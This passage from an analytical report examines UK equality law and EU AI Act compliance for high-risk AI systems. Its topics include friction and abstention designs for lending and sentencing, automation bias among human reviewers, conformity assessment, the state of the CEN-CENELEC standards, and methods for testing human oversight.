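| Predicted probability of repaying | Entropy (bits) | Above the threshold? | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
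|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | No | 450 | 350 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | Yes | 50 | 150 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 | Yes | 50 | 150 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | No | 450 | 350 |

The rule affects 10% of group A and 30% of group B, although both groups are equally likely to repay.

Sargeant and colleagues ask whether this would be lawful in the UK, mainly under the Equality Act 2010. They don't analyse the EU's AI Act, so an EU provider can learn from their reasoning but can't rely on their conclusions.

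They consider direct discrimination unlikely, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership, including the quality of the data and how well the model fits it. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

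In lending, abstention creates two processes. Most applicants get a fast and fairly consistent AI-assisted decision. The others wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues consider this a disadvantage in the legal sense if it falls more heavily on a protected group. A lender could respond that it wants to prevent wrongful refusals, but it would then have to show that withholding predictions reduces errors and that less discriminatory measures wouldn't be enough. Such measures include correcting the model's probabilities, setting different thresholds for different groups, and using friction.

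Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction because everyone goes through the same process and the loan officer loses no information. Friction could still be unlawful if the flags led to biased decisions. The case against the lender is stronger if the model's probabilities are less accurate for one group, because the lender could have corrected them.

The second example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime. Public authorities in the UK have an additional duty to actively consider equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the ruling did not depend on proof that it was.

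The argument for friction seems weaker in criminal justice. Sargeant and colleagues accept that an unaided human decision is the constitutional baseline there, so it is harder to call the absence of a prediction a disadvantage. Judges may also find it hard to ignore a score once they have seen it. In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required five written warnings with every report from COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges much more sceptical.

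Friction may also appeal to organisations as a way to avoid legal safeguards. Under a 2025 reform of UK data protection law, certain safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". An organisation might argue that anyone who sees a yellow flag and clicks "approve" is meaningfully involved. To discourage this rubber-stamping, Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the entropy, whether the system intervened, and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the prediction.

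Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether friction leads to better decisions, and it could easily lead to worse ones. In the invented example, the model on its own would approve 500 applicants from each group, everyone with a probability above 0.5. If loan officers treated the flag as a reason to refuse, approvals would fall to 450 in group A and 350 in group B. In the research they cite, most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A few decision-makers did better than the model, but there is no established way to identify them in advance.

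Neither design helps with confident mistakes, because a wrong prediction that the model gives a 95% probability doesn't trigger the rule. Sargeant and colleagues also assume that nobody tampers with the uncertainty estimates, although the attacks by Ledda and colleagues show that such tampering is possible.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

All of these designs depend on reviewers using their own judgement, but many defer to the machine. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, discusses examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In Durham, England, police officers had the final say over what happened to a suspect but frequently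 followed a tool's rating of the risk of reoffending. When reviewers rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it made the decisions alone.

Explanations can make the problem worse. Sargeant and colleagues cite experiments in which people accepted a model's output more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. This complicates ELSA's case for interpretability. Showing a doctor three similar patients could help them notice a mistake, but it could also make a wrong diagnosis look well supported. Only a trial with doctors can show which effect is stronger. Certified explanations need such trials too, because an explanation that withstands tampering can still lead someone to accept a wrong answer.

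Too little trust is harmful as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these errors but also overrules 45 of the 900 correct answers. This leaves 115 errors, 15 more than without the reviewer. A provider should therefore measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, under realistic time pressure and separately for each affected group.

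Gaube and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of human oversight to working conditions. People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. As they do less of the work themselves, they may lose the expertise they need to supervise it. Training and a better interface can help with some of this, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per case will struggle with any design.

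Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend spreading oversight over several roles. A radiologist can correct a single report but is unlikely to notice that a classifier is slowly getting worse on images from one type of scanner. Someone who analyses results from many patients can notice this and have the model retrained, and a compliance officer can insist on the retraining. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting these roles and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This was a planning exercise, so it provides no evidence that the template reduces harm.

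Gaube and colleagues raise the possibility that humans can't oversee systems of several interacting AI agents in real time, and suggest that these systems may need built-in limits on their behaviour before anyone deploys them. A provider whose reviewers can't keep up would then have to restrict what the system can do, because another reviewer would mostly share the blame for failures without improving oversight much.

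## Showing compliance under the EU AI Act

A provider with a robustness proof and an oversight design still has to show that these satisfy the law. The AI Act sets a procedure for this but leaves most technical details to standards, many of which are late. Largely for that reason, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

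A provider that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore use a credit model for years without anyone assessing it under the Act.

### The provider's procedure

The provider begins by classifying the system. A model that rates loan applicants is high-risk because Annex III includes credit scoring. A classifier for medical scans is high-risk if EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic software. The 2026 amendment narrowed the high-risk category somewhat. Features that only improve convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

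Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't actually overturn its output.

Next, the provider works out its duties. For a high-risk system, these include meeting the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and having a quality management system under Article 17. A provider that builds on another company's model must also agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access it will get. That access affects which proofs are possible, because exact verification and bound propagation need the network's weights, whereas randomised smoothing needs only its outputs.

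The provider then decides which standards to follow. They are voluntary, but a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, whereas a provider that uses its own method has to justify it.

Proofs and test results go into the technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the requirements. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they set in advance. For the scan classifier, a provider might commit to certifying at least 85% of test scans from each type of scanner at a given ε. The documentation should then contain the threat model, the method and software version, the certified share for each scanner type, and the number of timeouts. It should also include the results of an oversight test, as evidence that the design required by Article 14 works.

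The instructions for use should state the limits of both. If the proofs don't cover images from an unfamiliar scanner, the hospital needs to know before it buys one.

The type of system determines who checks the file. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control", meaning the provider assesses itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outsider sees the robustness proof unless an authority asks for it.

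Biometric systems are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside assessment. Their providers can choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or official substitutes. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which often involves a notified body. This body can ask for further evidence, so a provider may have to explain why it chose a particular ε. Providers could have trouble finding an assessor. Notified bodies for existing product laws may assess high-risk AI under certain conditions without a separate designation, but only for 18 months after the amendment took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026, so the arrangement ends in January 2028,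 about six months before the duties for products begin.

If the assessment succeeds, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database. By signing, the provider takes legal responsibility for the claim that the system complies.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. The provider needs a new conformity assessment if it makes a change that affects compliance and that it didn't plan for in the original assessment. The provider could therefore describe expected retraining in the original file and commit to releasing an update only if the new model reaches the same certified share. Reviewers may also need a new test, because a retrained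 model can make different kinds of mistakes.

### The state of the standards

The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The subjects include human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A joint committee, JTC 21, does the work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, lists 18 published documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. Most of those relevant to the Act's requirements were still drafts, marked with the prefix "prEN".

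| Subject | Document | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft for comment, May 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (part of Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft for comment, May 2026 |
| Robustness (part of Article 15) | None among the main projects in the Luxembourg overview | Unclear |
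| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

EN 18286, the only finished standard in this table, became applicable after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything", which seems exaggerated. The standard helps a provider organise its governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, but a provider could follow it carefully and still sell a fragile classifier that no doctor can oversee.

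The largest gap in the standards is on robustness. A provider can't yet look up which disturbances to cover or what certified share is enough. A draft may exist, since the Luxembourg overview names only 17 of the 35 projects. Even a finished standard may not set one figure for all systems, because a scan classifier and a credit model face different threats.

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its second part covers formal methods, which include exact verification and bound propagation, and could help a provider describe a proof in terms that an assessor recognises. However, an international standard gives no presumption of compliance unless a European body adopts it and the Commission publishes its reference.

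Some products with digital components can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by meeting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of such products. Meeting that law doesn't satisfy the article's requirements for accuracy or robustness.

### Should private bodies write the rules?

ELSA objects on democratic grounds to letting private bodies decide what the law requires, and this objection now applies to a more concrete case than it did in 2023. Many providers will follow the standards of CEN and CENELEC to gain the presumption of compliance.

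Another complaint is a lack of transparency. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Reading draft standards can also cost money. DIN sells *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, from €105.20. That is little for a bank but could discourage a patients' group that wants to read several drafts.

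Defenders can point to the Commission's control over the start and end of the process. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it requests the standards, reviews the results and publishes the references only if its assessment is positive. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains to trade unionists that, between the request and the review, anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry without belonging to a standards body.

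But that right to comment has become weaker. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if its enquiry has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments on such a draft will be left for the next version of the standard, although it presents the open enquiry as a guarantee of "full transparency and inclusiveness". A disability organisation could therefore identify a serious flaw in the oversight standard and still see the flawed version published. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary.

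The better defence of standards is that most Annex III providers assess themselves, and without a standard they would also choose the criteria, which may be worse. ELSA worried about private certifiers, but a private certifier may never assess a credit model. If standards fail, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications". That would address part of the democratic objection, but the Commission would have to find the technical expertise.

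The objection is more convincing for some subjects than for others. Engineers are well placed to standardise how to calculate a certified radius, but a committee of technical experts has no special authority to decide how many wrongful loan refusals a reviewer may miss, because that is a judgement about people's rights. Nobody can yet know whether these standards make high-risk systems safer, because the duties haven't begun to apply.

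### ELSA's research and advice

ELSA planned to examine such mechanisms, including what policymakers need from them. By February 2024, its researchers had written an analysis of governance regimes that summarised their workshops and interviews on the assumptions behind AI certification. The CORDIS summary doesn't give the number of interviewees or any findings, so providers can't use it to learn which assumptions to distrust.

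Some ELSA participants worked on P2976, the IEEE standard for explainable AI. The standard is outside the AI Act's main route for showing compliance because the IEEE isn't one of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI).

Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University lists several contributions under "Policy Impact" in a presentation of ELSA's results. They include an independent expert study on technical ways to implement Article 50, which, among other things, requires providers to mark AI-generated content. ELSA also contributed to a panel on loss of control and gave a talk on lessons from cybersecurity, both at workshops of the EU AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

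These items show that EU officials had access to ELSA's advice, but not that they followed it. The presentation identifies no passage in a code or guideline that can be traced to an ELSA recommendation. The subjects are also only loosely related to the certification and oversight that a provider of a high-risk system would encounter. Article 50 applies to many systems that aren't high-risk, and the workshops dealt with general-purpose models. ELSA's technical papers are probably more useful to such a provider than its policy advice.

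### Checklist or experiment?

An assessor can examine a robustness proof by checking its assumptions and running the verifier again. Compliance with Article 14, which covers human oversight, is harder to test because the result depends on people. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a short position paper from outside ELSA, describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

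A checklist might ask whether reviewers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can answer these questions quickly and use them to compare providers. But a reviewer can attend the training, know where the button is and still approve nearly everything. Adding more questions doesn't solve this, since there could always be another about skills, working hours or shift length.

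In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct them accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different explanations. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which a training certificate would not have revealed.

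Langer and colleagues warn that experiments are expensive, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 wrong outputs, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewers could be mediocre or very good. To estimate a rate near 70% to within five percentage points, a provider needs about

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

wrong outputs. If the model errs in 5% of cases, reviewers must go through some 6,460 cases to encounter that many. At five minutes each, this takes about 540 hours, before any separate analysis for different groups of patients. The formula also treats every case as independent, although one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real number would probably be higher.

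The provider could save time by planting extra errors. If a quarter of the cases were wrong, about 1,300 cases would be enough. But reviewers would then meet an error about every 20 minutes instead of every 100, which would probably keep them more alert than in a normal week, so the test would overstate how well they catch errors. Testing in the workplace is more realistic. The 2026 amendment makes this easier for AI in products by extending the Act's rules on pre-sale testing in real-world conditions to these systems, subject to safeguards.

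Results may not transfer from one hospital to another, or still hold after a software update or a change of staff. Some errors are also hard to score. An experimenter usually knows whether a scan shows a tumour, but people can disagree about whether a loan refusal was fair, because some definitions of fairness conflict.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This seems too lenient for high-risk systems, since the most worrying case is one where the checklist is perfect but the reviewer is inattentive. A more cautious provider would run at least a small experiment before sale, use the checklist for routine audits, and repeat the experiment after major changes or when monitoring shows that reviewers almost never disagree with the model's output. The oversight standard should ideally specify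 when an experiment is necessary. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a provider can always argue afterwards that its design was the best possible.

Bauer proposes a financial test instead. A company that sells AI-assisted expert work could promise to pay its client if the work fails and the human fallback doesn't fix it. A company with poor oversight would find this promise expensive. But clients can't prove every failure. If a failure costs the client *v* and the client can prove it with probability θ, the payment must be at least *v*/θ to compensate the client on average. For example, if the loss is €1 million and the client can prove half of failures, the payment must be at least €2 million.

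This is more than the loss, and some courts won't enforce such a clause. Bauer's model suggests that the idea fails wherever courts limit payments to the actual loss and proof is imperfect. The model uses assumed figures instead of estimates from real contracts, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted the necessary legal argument. The promise would also protect paying clients better than the rejected loan applicant or misdiagnosed patient, who usually has no contract with the provider.
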